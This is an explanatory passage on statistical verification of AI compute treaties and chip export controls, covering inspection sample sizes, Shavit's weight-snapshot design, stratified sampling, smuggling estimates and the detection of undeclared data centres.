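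Raising the detection probability to 99 per cent only doubles the sample, to 2,400. But to be certain of finding one of the 9,600, inspectors would have to examine 4,990,401 chips, one more than the number that comply.

A clean sample of 1,200 chips is strong evidence that the country has fewer than 9,600 violating chips, but it doesn't prove that the country has kept every rule. A country with 1,000 violating chips would pass about 79 per cent of the time.

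This difference in numbers largely explains why export enforcement and treaty verification need different kinds of checks. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a think tank's working paper, estimates that inspecting one chip costs about $200, excluding fixed costs. At that price, 4.5 million inspections would cost $900 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security has a budget of just under $200 million and fewer than 600 staff, according to CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*. A software location check costs very little for each additional chip, so an agency can run it on all five million and send people only to the chips that fail. The check reveals little about each chip, but it suits export enforcement because an agency looking for individual chips has to cover nearly all of them.

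Treaty inspectors can spend far more time on each chip. If one inspector spent a full working day on each of the 1,200 chips, a team of six could finish in less than a year. They could open the server, look for tampering, confirm the chip's model and go through its records with the operator.

Export enforcers can use sampling too, if they are looking for large-scale smuggling. CNAS proposed in 2023 that the bureau keep a register of exported chips and inspect a random sample. With a million chips abroad, 229 inspections would give a 90 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of 10,000. Repeating this every six months would mean inspecting roughly one chip in 2,000 each year. But CNAS also said that smuggling should ideally be held to tens or hundreds of chips a year. To have the same chance of detecting the diversion of 100 chips, the bureau would need about 23,000 inspections every six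 months. That is about 46,000 a year, and the proposed programme could handle only 30,000.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (June 2025) estimated that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024. It recommended software that would let owners prove where each chip was, partly because this would identify the smuggled chips and the exporters responsible. A random sample can confirm that smuggling is widespread, but it identifies only the few smuggled chips that happen to be in it.

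### Presence today and use last month

The figure of 1,200 is right only if inspectors can recognise a violating chip when they examine it. They can if the chip is of the wrong type or isn't where it should be. But a chip used to train a prohibited model in March and to answer customers' questions in April looks like any other chip in May, and finding a chip switched off today doesn't show that it was off last week. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore requires continual verification of chips that have to stay off.

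Suppose inspectors examine 1,200 chips on one random day in every 90, and the chips keep no record of their work. A 30-day run has a one-in-three chance of being under way that day, so the detection probability drops from 90 to 30 per cent. If the operator pauses the job when the inspectors arrive, the probability falls to zero.

To detect past use, inspectors need a record that the operator can't alter. The record could come from the chip itself or from equipment outside it, such as Kimpson's current probe or the network gateway in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The gateway covers only traffic entering and leaving the data centre, so it is better at stopping an operator from secretly exporting a finished model than at revealing the training itself.

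### Shavit's sampling design

In Shavit's 2023 proposal, the chip itself takes snapshots of the model's weights at random moments, about once every ten days. The timing is random because an operator who knew it could load harmless weights just before each snapshot. The chip's firmware (its built-in software) stores a hash of each snapshot where the operator can't change it.

If an inspector later picks the chip, they check its serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. The operator must then supply the weights and the matching training record. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections, but expects most such attacks to leave physical damage that an inspector would notice.

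Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − (*H* ÷ *aTC*) × (1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ ÷ *T*

Here *p* is the detection probability, *C* the number of chips, *a* the FLOP that one chip performs in a day, *H* the size of the run in FLOP and *T* its length in days. *T*ₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days, and *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip takes each day.

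The formula is a version of zero-defect sampling. A run needs *H* ÷ *aT* chips, so *H* ÷ *aTC* is the share of all chips that took part, equivalent to *r* ÷ *N*. The next term, 1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ), is the chance that a participating chip took at least one snapshot. For a chip that takes one every ten days on average and is checked after 30 days, that chance is 95 per cent. The last factor reduces the sample when the run lasts several monitoring periods, because inspectors then have several chances to catch it.

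The next table gives Shavit's figures for inspections per year, assuming H100s, monthly rounds and a 90 per cent chance of detection. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM are real language models, while the other two rows are projections for larger ones.

| Run to be caught | Size (FLOP) | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
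| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 280-billion-weight model | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| One-trillion-weight model | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit also considered a future in which the world had ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of about 10^25 FLOP would then need only a third as many chips, so inspectors would have to take three times as many samples to find one of them, about 232,000 a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

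These numbers are higher than you would expect from 1,200 a month, mainly because Shavit assumes that a violator runs its chips at their full rated speed. On that assumption, a 30-day run of 10^25 FLOP in the invented country needs about 3,900 chips instead of 9,600, so inspectors have to examine about 3,100 chips a month.

The estimate is still fairly accurate even though the world's stock of chips has grown. It is based on ten million fast chips, which equal 30 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million, about two-thirds as many if their figure is in H100-equivalents. For this stock, the formula gives about 155,000 inspections a year. The treaty's limit affects the result much more, since a limit of 10^24 FLOP would raise the number to more than 1.5 million.

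Using fewer chips for longer would do little to help someone evade the inspections. In the invented country, a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP takes 790 chips. A monthly sample of 1,200 chips has only a 17 per cent chance of including one of them, but over twelve months the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Shavit finds that stretching a run, even to a hundred times its length, lowers the detection probability by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for less time doesn't help either, because it spreads the same number of snapshots over more chips, which makes an incriminating snapshot easier to find.

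However, the guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the limit, *H*. Snapshots from the first *H* FLOP of training aren't incriminating, because the developer might have stopped there, so inspectors need another *H* FLOP in which to catch a chip. To catch every run above 10^25 FLOP by the time it reaches that size, they would have to treat anything above 5 × 10^24 FLOP as suspicious and take twice as many samples.

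### What has been built since 2023

Shavit's design left several problems for others to solve. The firmware has to find the weights in the chip's memory, and different programs arrange them differently. There was also no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling. Shavit expected some chips would have to be exempt until researchers found one, and the guarantee wouldn't cover those chips. The design also depends on recognising forged training records.

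Researchers have made the most progress on training records. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records a compact fingerprint of the model at every training step, along with hashes of the data, and repeats randomly chosen steps to check them. Liu and Sharma tested it on language models with 100 million to two billion weights. For the largest model, the system made training at most 19 per cent longer and increased memory use by at most 11 per cent.

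The system was meant to help scientists trust one another's results, and verifying a treaty would be harder. A developer can use it to certify a declared run, but inspectors can't use it to find undeclared runs. The fast version also relies on an obfuscated program running on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't forge or alter this program, which is a riskier assumption if the developer is a state.

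Logging by the chip itself is further from ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty kinds of hardware control and judged that counting operations on the chip still requires research and development. He cites an estimate that chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If work had begun when the review appeared, in April 2026, most chips would not have them until the 2030s. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the chips contained what the makers promised. Scher and Thiergart suggest testing a few chips picked at random from the factory.

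### Servers, sites and chip types

The formula assumes that inspectors pick chips independently. But opening a server takes some effort, so they might test all eight chips in each one and reach 1,200 chips after 150 servers. The chips in a large training run need fast connections, so they probably fill whole servers, in this case 1,200 of the country's 625,000. Inspectors who open 150 servers have only a 25 per cent chance of finding at least one used in the training run. If they instead test one chip in each of 1,200 servers picked at random, the chance is 90 per cent.

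Inspectors should therefore sample servers and test one chip in each, or sample whole racks if a run would fill them. Testing all eight chips in each of 150 servers would work just as well if the violating chips were scattered one to a server, but inspectors can't assume they are.

The choice of sites matters even more. Suppose inspectors visit five of the fifty facilities and test 240 chips at each. If the whole run is at one facility, they have only a 10 per cent chance of visiting it. Testing 24 chips at every facility instead would raise the detection probability to 91 per cent with the same number of tests. If the violator spreads the run evenly over all fifty sites, the probability is still 90 per cent.

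Dividing a population into groups and sampling each is called stratified sampling, and the groups are called strata. The IAEA manual gives a simple rule for it. For each stratum, inspectors calculate the sample they would need if the whole violation were there. If only part of it is there, their chance of missing it in that stratum is higher:

chance of missing it in one stratum = *b*^(share of the violation in that stratum)

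They multiply these chances together to get the chance of missing it everywhere. The shares add up to one, so the product is *b* again, however the violator divides the material. In one of the manual's examples, a diverter takes 1,500 kg of uranium from five of a factory's seven strata. Inspectors have a 30 to 85 per cent chance of missing the loss in each of the five, but only a 4 per cent chance of missing it in all of them. The manual also treats the problem as a contest between an inspector and a diverter who picks the division that is hardest to detect. This gives almost the same sample sizes, for instance 479 items instead of 470 in the largest sample of feed material.

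The same rule works for different types of chip. Suppose the country had four million H100s and 400,000 B200s, with each B200 equal to 2.5 H100s. Its capacity would still be five million H100-equivalents, but a run that needs 9,600 H100s could use 3,840 B200s instead. If inspectors chose 1,200 chips at random regardless of type, the probability of detecting a run that used only B200s would fall to 65 per cent. Under the rule, they would test 960 H100s and 240 B200s. Each B200 would then be 2.5 times as likely to be chosen as each H100, and the probability would stay at 90 per cent.

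The IAEA's usual sample-size formula assumes that every item in a stratum contains the same amount of nuclear material. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) points out that this is rarely quite true. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) examines a diverter who empties as few items as possible by choosing the fullest ones, which leaves fewer empty items for inspectors to find.

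For example, suppose half the Huawei 910Bs in a stratum perform 280 trillion operations a second and the other half 400 trillion. If inspectors base the sample on the average of 340 trillion, a violator who uses only the faster half needs 15 per cent fewer chips than they assumed, and the detection probability falls from 90 to 86 per cent. Inspectors can avoid this by giving each variant its own stratum or by assuming that every chip is the fastest variant.

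### When the test on each chip can fail

The formula also assumes that the test never misses a violating chip. If it catches only half, and the misses are independent, inspectors can compensate by doubling the sample from 1,200 to 2,400. Burr and colleagues give a fuller formula. For each possible number of violating items in the sample, they multiply the chance of drawing that many by the chance that the test misses all of them, then add up the results. Their calculation allows for systematic error, which can make the test miss several items for the same reason.

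Shared failures are harder to overcome. If there is an even chance that the operator has found a trick that works on every chip, 1,200 inspections give a detection probability of 45 per cent, and no number of inspections can raise it above 50 per cent. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing by the British institute BISI, smugglers can pass an audit by displaying non-working replica servers while the real chips are elsewhere. An inspector who only reads labels could check every replica and find nothing wrong, but switching one on would expose it.

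Inspectors can look for shared failures by trying the test on a known violation. When Kimpson gave his monitor recordings of undisguised training, the working version flagged all of them, while a version with badly chosen reference recordings flagged only 0.17 per cent. However, a monitor can pass this check and still miss disguised training. In another experiment, he mixed 18 short stretches of training into the 340 stretches of permitted work that set the alarm threshold. The monitor still caught more than 99 per cent of undisguised training but missed one form of disguised training entirely.

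False alarms are also a problem when a single defect fails the whole sample. If a test wrongly flags 1 per cent of compliant chips, 1,200 inspections will produce about 12 false alarms. Even with a perfect test, inspectors will sometimes find that a chip has gone missing for innocent reasons. If each of the fifty facilities has 30 chips that nobody can account for, as in the earlier chip balance, a random sample of 1,200 has a 30 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors should therefore respond to a defect by looking more closely and drawing a larger sample before anyone accuses the state of cheating. They should have time for both, because they have so few chips to examine.

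### Short notice and shared runs

Choosing chips at random is of little use if the operator learns early which ones were chosen. An operator who received the list of 1,200 serial numbers a day in advance could move a hidden job off those chips within minutes. Inspectors can instead announce only the building they will visit and draw the serial numbers once inside. Even then, the operator may have time to stop the job, so inspectors still need records of past use. Shavit warns that an operator might install the required firmware that keeps these records only just before an inspection, so chips may have to prove earlier that they are running it.

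The CNAS working paper proposes a cheaper method for checking location. Every two weeks the bureau would pick chips at random, and their owners would have to post them to one of about thirty US government offices abroad. The deadline would be too short for an owner to bring a chip back from China or Russia unnoticed. Data centres already replace failed chips, and CNAS estimates that inspections would require 10 to 100 times fewer swaps than ordinary breakdowns. If a treaty used this method, however, inspectors would learn less about how a chip was used, because posting it would separate it from its server and from whatever the server was running.

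Several companies could also share a run so that none of them used many chips. Suppose a different company owns each of the fifty facilities. An inspector who suspected one company of carrying out the whole run would need to test only 24 of its 100,000 chips. But if all fifty companies contributed 192 chips each, those 24 tests would have less than a 5 per cent chance of finding a chip used in the run. Shavit proposes treating all the owners as one and sampling their combined stock. In the invented country, that again means about 1,200 tests, but inspectors need access to all fifty companies and have to pool the results. Detecting a run shared between countries would require the same arrangement internationally.

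### Chips that are not on the register

Inspectors can sample only chips they know about. If the 9,600 chips in a prohibited run were never on the register, no sample from it could include them. Inspectors can find the chips that Shavit would exempt from logging, but they can't read a history of what those chips did. Even if a sample has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation, a clean result supports a conclusion only about chips on the register and violations that the test can recognise.

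## What a missed chip means

Every missed chip matters to an export agency, because each smuggled chip adds to the buyer's computing capacity. A treaty verifier can miss thousands of chips and still expose a violation if one chip triggers an alarm. If none does, even a fairly small number of chips could be enough for a prohibited training run.

In the earlier location-check example, an agency flagged 27,000 of 30,000 diverted chips. If it could recover all of those, it would undo nine-tenths of the damage. Under a treaty, the same result would be more than enough to expose the violation. But the 3,000 chips still missing could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 96 days, so the verifier would have to keep looking for them.

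### How many smuggled chips are too many

The harm from smuggling grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips smuggled. A buyer can use a single server to answer customers' questions, and a company with a large cluster can use a few hundred more chips to run extra experiments. The proportion is only rough because newer chips do more work, and the first few thousand chips may be worth more to a laboratory than later ones if they make it possible to train a large model.

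In a CNAS working paper from October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald tried to work out how many smuggled chips would be too many. An AI laboratory then needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips to train a frontier model, and China would need enough for several laboratories to keep pace with the United States. They concluded that smuggling should ideally stay well below what one laboratory needed, at tens or hundreds of chips a year. Enforcement would still be useful above that level because it would raise costs for the smugglers' customers.

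Fist and Grunewald's best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would reach China in 2023. For 2024, they saw a 50 per cent chance of more than 12,500 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their second CNAS paper on the subject, published in June 2025, gave a median estimate for 2024 of about 140,000, eleven times the earlier figure. The bottom of the new range, 10,000 chips, was far above the level they had called ideal.

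The earlier estimate of the smuggling has since been revised, but the CNAS summary of the new paper gives no new upper limit. It measures the damage as smuggled chips' share of the computing capacity that China acquired in 2024, which was between 1 and 40 per cent for training (median 10 per cent) and between 1 and 30 per cent for inference (median 6 per cent).

A share is probably the better measure now. The 2023 ceiling made sense for keeping Chinese laboratories from assembling their first large clusters of controlled chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories by the end of 2025. Another 300 smuggled H100s would add 0.025 per cent to that.

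### Estimating a total from known cases

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which would be roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's AI compute at the top of that range.

The first of Epoch's two methods starts from twelve alleged cases of diversion, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that. In the larger one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. The other is the 50,000-chip gap at Megaspeed.

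Epoch then discounts the allegations. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware reached China, and anywhere from none to all of the Megaspeed chips. It also assumes that reporting overall is about 80 per cent accurate. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. To allow for smuggling that nobody discovered, the last step is a division:

total smuggled = adjusted allegations ÷ share of smuggling detected

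| Assumed share detected | Total implied by 150,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 80% | 190,000 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

This simplifies Epoch's calculation, which draws each uncertain value at random many times. Epoch's full version gives a median of about 530,000 and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the assumed detection rate accounts for nearly the whole range.

Nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI uses a median of 25 per cent and an interval from 10 to 80 per cent, guided by detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments. However, one of the report's notes gives the upper end as 60 per cent instead, which would raise the lowest total in the simplified calculation from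 190,000 to 250,000.

The other method starts from the sellers inside China. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors advertising online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch assumes that there were between 38 and 150 sellers that year and that, for most of the period, each sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for chips that buyers obtained in other ways. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

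The seller method doesn't use the detection rate, so it is a useful check on the first result. But it depends on another poorly known figure, the number of chips each seller handles, which could vary almost sixtyfold. The two methods also share some evidence, because five of the twelve diversion cases also appear among the resale cases. Epoch combines the methods by averaging their simulated results, and says this narrows the interval. The narrower interval is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent.

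Known cases are a poor basis for estimating how many chips are smuggled. C4ADS searched public records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, from 2023 to 2025. It says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume. A rise in known cases is also hard to interpret. If an agency hires twice as many investigators and finds 20,000 smuggled chips instead of 10,000, smuggling may have doubled or stayed the same.

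Random inspections avoid this problem because the agency knows each chip's chance of selection. If it picks 1,000 chips at random from a register of a million and finds that 30 have been diverted, it can estimate that smugglers have taken about 30,000, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 19,000 to 41,000. The estimate covers only chips on the register, but it doesn't require a guess about how often smugglers get caught.

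### Missing a chip under a treaty

A treaty verifier can miss a violating chip because nobody picked it for inspection, it wrongly passed inspection, or it was never on the register.

Inspectors choose the sample size knowing that the sample will leave out most violating chips. In the invented country, a sample of 1,200 chips has a 90 per cent chance of exposing a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP, even though it includes, on average, only 2.3 of the run's 9,600 chips. Inspectors can therefore miss more than 9,590 violating chips and still have good evidence of the run.

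A chip that inspectors examine and wrongly pass does reduce the detection probability. If a test recognises a share *d* of the violating chips it examines, and its errors are independent, then:

detection probability ≈ 1 − (1 − *d* × *r* ÷ *N*)^*n*

As before, *r* is the number of violating chips, *N* the number on the register and *n* the number inspected. If the test wrongly passes one violating chip in five, *d* is 0.8 and the detection probability falls from 90 to 84 per cent. Inspectors could restore it to 90 per cent by examining 1,500 chips instead of 1,200.

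The calculation is too optimistic if the test fails on particular chips and the violator knows which ones. Suppose the test works perfectly on four million of the country's chips but can't read the records of the other million, which are an older model. The test fails on one chip in five on average, but a violator who ran the whole job on the older chips would never be caught, however many chips inspectors examined. The verifier therefore needs to know the test's success rate for the type of chip in the register on which it works least well.

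A larger sample doesn't help detect chips that are absent from the register. The table gives the detection probability for the same run of 9,600 chips.

| Where the 9,600 chips are | 1,200 inspections | 2,400 inspections | Every registered chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the register, and the test always works | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| On the register, and the test misses one in five at random | 84% | 97.5% | Almost 100% |
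| On the register, all of a type the test can't read | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Not on the register | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A violator with enough chips both on and off the register would use whichever set was safer. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a run on registered chips and a 40 per cent chance of finding an unregistered site, the violator would use the unregistered chips and face a 40 per cent chance of being caught. Doubling the sample of registered chips would raise the chance of catching a run on them to 99 per cent, but it wouldn't help inspectors find unregistered sites, so the money would be better spent looking for those.

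Chips smuggled past export controls can also be missing from a treaty register. If China joined a treaty and nobody declared the chips already smuggled in, there would be enough unregistered chips for about 69 simultaneous month-long runs of 10^25 FLOP each, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

### When a few hundred chips become dangerous

Suppose 300 H100s are missing from the register. If smugglers had taken them to a prohibited country, the buyer would gain their computing capacity as soon as the chips were plugged in. Under a treaty that limits each training run to 10^25 FLOP, the same chips would pose little danger at first, because they would need 2.6 years to reach the limit when working together at 40 per cent utilisation. The table shows how quickly different numbers of missing chips could reach three of the limits in existing treaty proposals.

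| Missing H100s working together | Limit of 10^24 FLOP | Limit of 10^25 FLOP | Limit of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96 days | 2.6 years | 264 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |

A verifier has to judge a discrepancy by both the number of missing chips and the compute limit. 10,000 missing chips would take years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP, which leaves time for an investigation, but they could exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP within days, before inspectors could arrive.

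Small discrepancies can also add up. Thirty-two groups of 300 chips make 9,600, enough for a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month if somebody could get them to work on the same model. MIRI researchers wrote the draft treaty with the 16-chip threshold, and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened its registration rule because small groups of chips could be combined.

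If the treaty's parties cut its limit by two-thirds after a year because algorithms had improved, 300 chips could complete a prohibited run in about 321 days instead of 2.6 years. Inspectors might then need to look into a discrepancy they had reasonably set aside the year before.

### Slow leaks and failing hardware

Suppose the invented country's register misses 1,000 chips a year. That is 0.02 per cent of the stock, and one year's missing chips are too few for a month-long run of 10^25 FLOP. After ten years, 10,000 chips would be missing, which is enough.

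Some of them would have stopped working by then. In 2023 there were no public figures for how often export-controlled AI chips failed in heavily used data centres, so CNAS made an estimate. Nvidia's specification for the A100 implies that about 0.9 per cent fail each year. Evidence from the Titan supercomputer suggested that chips in intensive use might last only a fifth as long as specified, which would raise the A100's failure rate to about 5 per cent a year. Titan's chips, which were much older, failed at about 28 per cent a year.

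| Years of leaks at 1,000 chips a year | No failures | 5% fail each year | 28% fail each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 2,900 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 3,400 |
| Eventual maximum | None | 20,000 | 3,600 |

The hidden stock stops growing when as many chips fail each year as arrive. Its size is then the number of chips leaked each year divided by the annual failure rate. At a failure rate of 5 per cent, that is 20,000 chips, enough for two month-long runs at once. At 28 per cent, the stock never gets large enough for one month-long run. After about seven years, though, it would reach 3,200 chips, which is enough to finish a run in 90 days. At 5 per cent, it would reach that size in four years.

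Chip failures do even less to offset smuggling when smuggling is growing. Epoch AI's median estimates are that 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. At an annual failure rate of 5 per cent, about 8,000 of the first group would have failed during 2025, while sixty times as many arrived. Better algorithms can also outweigh the losses. If 1,000 hidden chips fall to 950 over a year in which the compute needed for a given model falls to a third, the remaining chips can do what 2,850 could have done a year earlier.

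Regular sampling is a better defence against slow leaks, provided the operator keeps the missing chips on the register. Suppose the 1,000 chips disappear steadily, at 83 a month. Each monthly sample of 1,200 has only a small chance of including a missing chip, but over the year inspectors would have a 79 per cent chance of picking at least one. They would then have to tell it apart from chips that had gone missing innocently.

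### Finding facilities that nobody declared

To find unregistered chips, inspectors have to look for the facilities that use them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and that they become much harder to detect below that size.

This judgement rests mainly on electricity use and heat. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and can fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but a facility that produces that much heat usually has a large cooling plant that satellites can see. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a big array of towers beside a small building is worth a closer look. Smaller computing sites tend to use the same kinds of cooling equipment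 as ordinary commercial buildings.

The number of data centres to check also rises quickly as the minimum size falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 that draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, or about 100 H100s. Electricity records would be of limited help, because a factory or a cryptocurrency mine can also draw 10 megawatts day and night, and a foreign inspectorate would need the utility's cooperation to see them.

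Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and may not always distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. They suggest thermal imaging could help by showing which buildings stay at a steady temperature all day. Inspectors would still have to go inside a suspected data centre to find out what kind of computers it holds.

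The evidence for a cut-off at 10,000 H100-equivalents is thin. It comes from one open-source project, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every facility above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed the only four below that size. A program that could find half of all small facilities would still miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure depends on a single analysis, which they say shows that facilities of that size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest size that anyone could detect. They add that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

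The cut-off depends on power use, so in terms of compute it will also shift as hardware improves. Newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a 10-megawatt building full of them has a capacity well above 10,000 H100-equivalents. An equally visible site could then finish a prohibited run sooner.

Deliberate concealment makes detection less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal. They describe the question as under-investigated and are very uncertain about what is possible. They also estimate from production figures and known owners that around a million chips worldwide may be impossible to trace. That number is a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it is of little use to a verifier looking for 9,600 chips.

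Public maps of data centres have gaps even where nobody is hiding anything. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of compute. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 100,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider sites a tenth that size mostly detectable. Their view is compatible with Epoch's warning, which covers only what Epoch can find from public sources.

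Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining methods that don't depend on one another. To use invented figures, if satellites had a 50 per cent chance of revealing a site, informants 40 per cent and electricity records 30 per cent, all three would miss it only 21 per cent of the time, assuming they fail independently. That assumption is weaker for small sites, because they have less visible cooling, use less electricity and employ fewer people who might report them.

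## A national compute statement worked through, with and without export location data

A treaty verifier would have to turn its counts, measurements, inspections and searches for hidden sites into a yearly statement that governments could act on. Suppose a treaty bans undeclared training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. In the statement below for the invented country, the stock figures are fifty times the corrected balance for one facility. Capacity is calculated at the H100's 16-bit rate, and the range given after measured use is one standard deviation.

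| Line | Figure for the year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Registered chips, 1 January | 5,000,000 | Invented |
| Arrivals | + 205,000 | Invented |
| Returns to manufacturers | − 156,000 | Invented |
| Scrapped chips | − 72,500 | Invented |
| Closing count, 31 December | 4,975,000 | Invented |
| Balance gap | 1,500 | Calculated |
| Capacity | 1.57 × 10^29 FLOP | Calculated from the average stock |
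| Declared use | 6.20 × 10^28 FLOP | Invented |
| Measured use | 6.21 ± 0.02 × 10^28 FLOP | Total invented, range calculated from an assumed 2 per cent error at each facility |
| Inspections | 18,000 chips: 3 missing, none with traces of prohibited work | Invented |
| Allowance for unregistered chips | Up to 50,000 | Invented |

The balance gap of 1,500 chips is only 0.03 per cent of the stock, but that many chips working together could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 193 days. If the chips disappeared steadily over the year, the inspectors' random sample of 18,000 should include about three of them, which is the number they found missing. This is only a rough check on the gap because three is a small count, and a loss of anywhere from 300 to 4,500 chips could plausibly have produced it.

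Measured use exceeds declared use by 10^26 FLOP, enough for ten prohibited runs. Even if the facilities' errors are independent, this difference is well within the measurement error, and the 95 per cent confidence interval reaches 44 runs. The difference is therefore almost no evidence of whether a single prohibited run took place. If the treaty instead capped the country's total at 7 × 10^28 FLOP a year, the same measurement would be good evidence of compliance, even if all fifty facilities shared the 2 per cent error.

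Only the inspections can provide evidence about single runs. Inspectors examine 1,500 chips a month, and their test detects four out of five violating chips. They therefore have a 90 per cent chance of catching a month-long run that uses 9,600 chips. This calculation assumes that every chip keeps a tamper-resistant record of its past work, which chipmakers have not yet made possible.

The allowance of 50,000 for unregistered chips has four parts. Sellers' records include 24,000 chips that nobody has traced, smugglers may have brought in 14,500, and the country's own chipmaker may have left 10,000 H100-equivalents undeclared. The balance gap accounts for the other 1,500. Each figure is an upper estimate, so the sum probably overstates the total. Even so, 50,000 may be too low. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips may be untraceable worldwide, and if the country had its share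 of those, the figure would be 250,000. Inspectors with access to sales records should be able to trace more chips than researchers working from public sources, but nobody knows how many more.

### How checks combine

Suppose power monitors in the declared facilities have a 50 per cent chance of noticing the run that inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching. If the two checks fail independently, the run escapes both only 5 per cent of the time:

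combined detection probability = 1 − (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.5) = 95%

But a state with enough unregistered chips could train the model at a hidden site, where there are no power monitors and inspectors don't know of any chips to sample. The next table adds one check at a time, with invented probabilities for each.

| Checks in place | Run on registered chips | Run at a hidden site | What a state choosing the safer route faces |
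|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inspections | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Power monitors added | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Search for hidden sites added | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Whistleblower programme added | 96.5% | 65% | 65% |

The whistleblower programme has a 30 per cent chance of exposing either kind of run. It adds only 1.5 percentage points to the overall chance of detection for a run on registered chips, but 15 for a run at the hidden site.

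Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. These three can cover hidden sites as well as declared ones, and could be ready sooner than the technical layers. It is unclear how effective they would be, because that depends on how many people are involved in a violation and how loyal they are. A small hidden site might employ only a few carefully chosen people, so the 30 per cent figure could be too high.

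A state could also split the run between 4,800 registered chips and 4,800 hidden ones. Inspections alone would have a 68 per cent chance of detecting the registered half. Even if the smaller hidden site had only a 25 per cent chance of being discovered, the overall chance of detection would be 76 per cent, so the state would do better to hide the whole run.

Checks reinforce one another most reliably when a violator has to get past all of them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip so that its owner can prove what the chip has done. To get compromised processors into use, for example, an attacker would have to alter factory equipment without the overseers noticing, interfere with the random assignment of processors to testing facilities, and escape a final test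 of one finished device in 1,000. This last test alone has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one device from a compromised batch of 1,000. Aarne and Petrie conclude that even imperfect versions of these checks would probably lead attackers to try something other than the factory.

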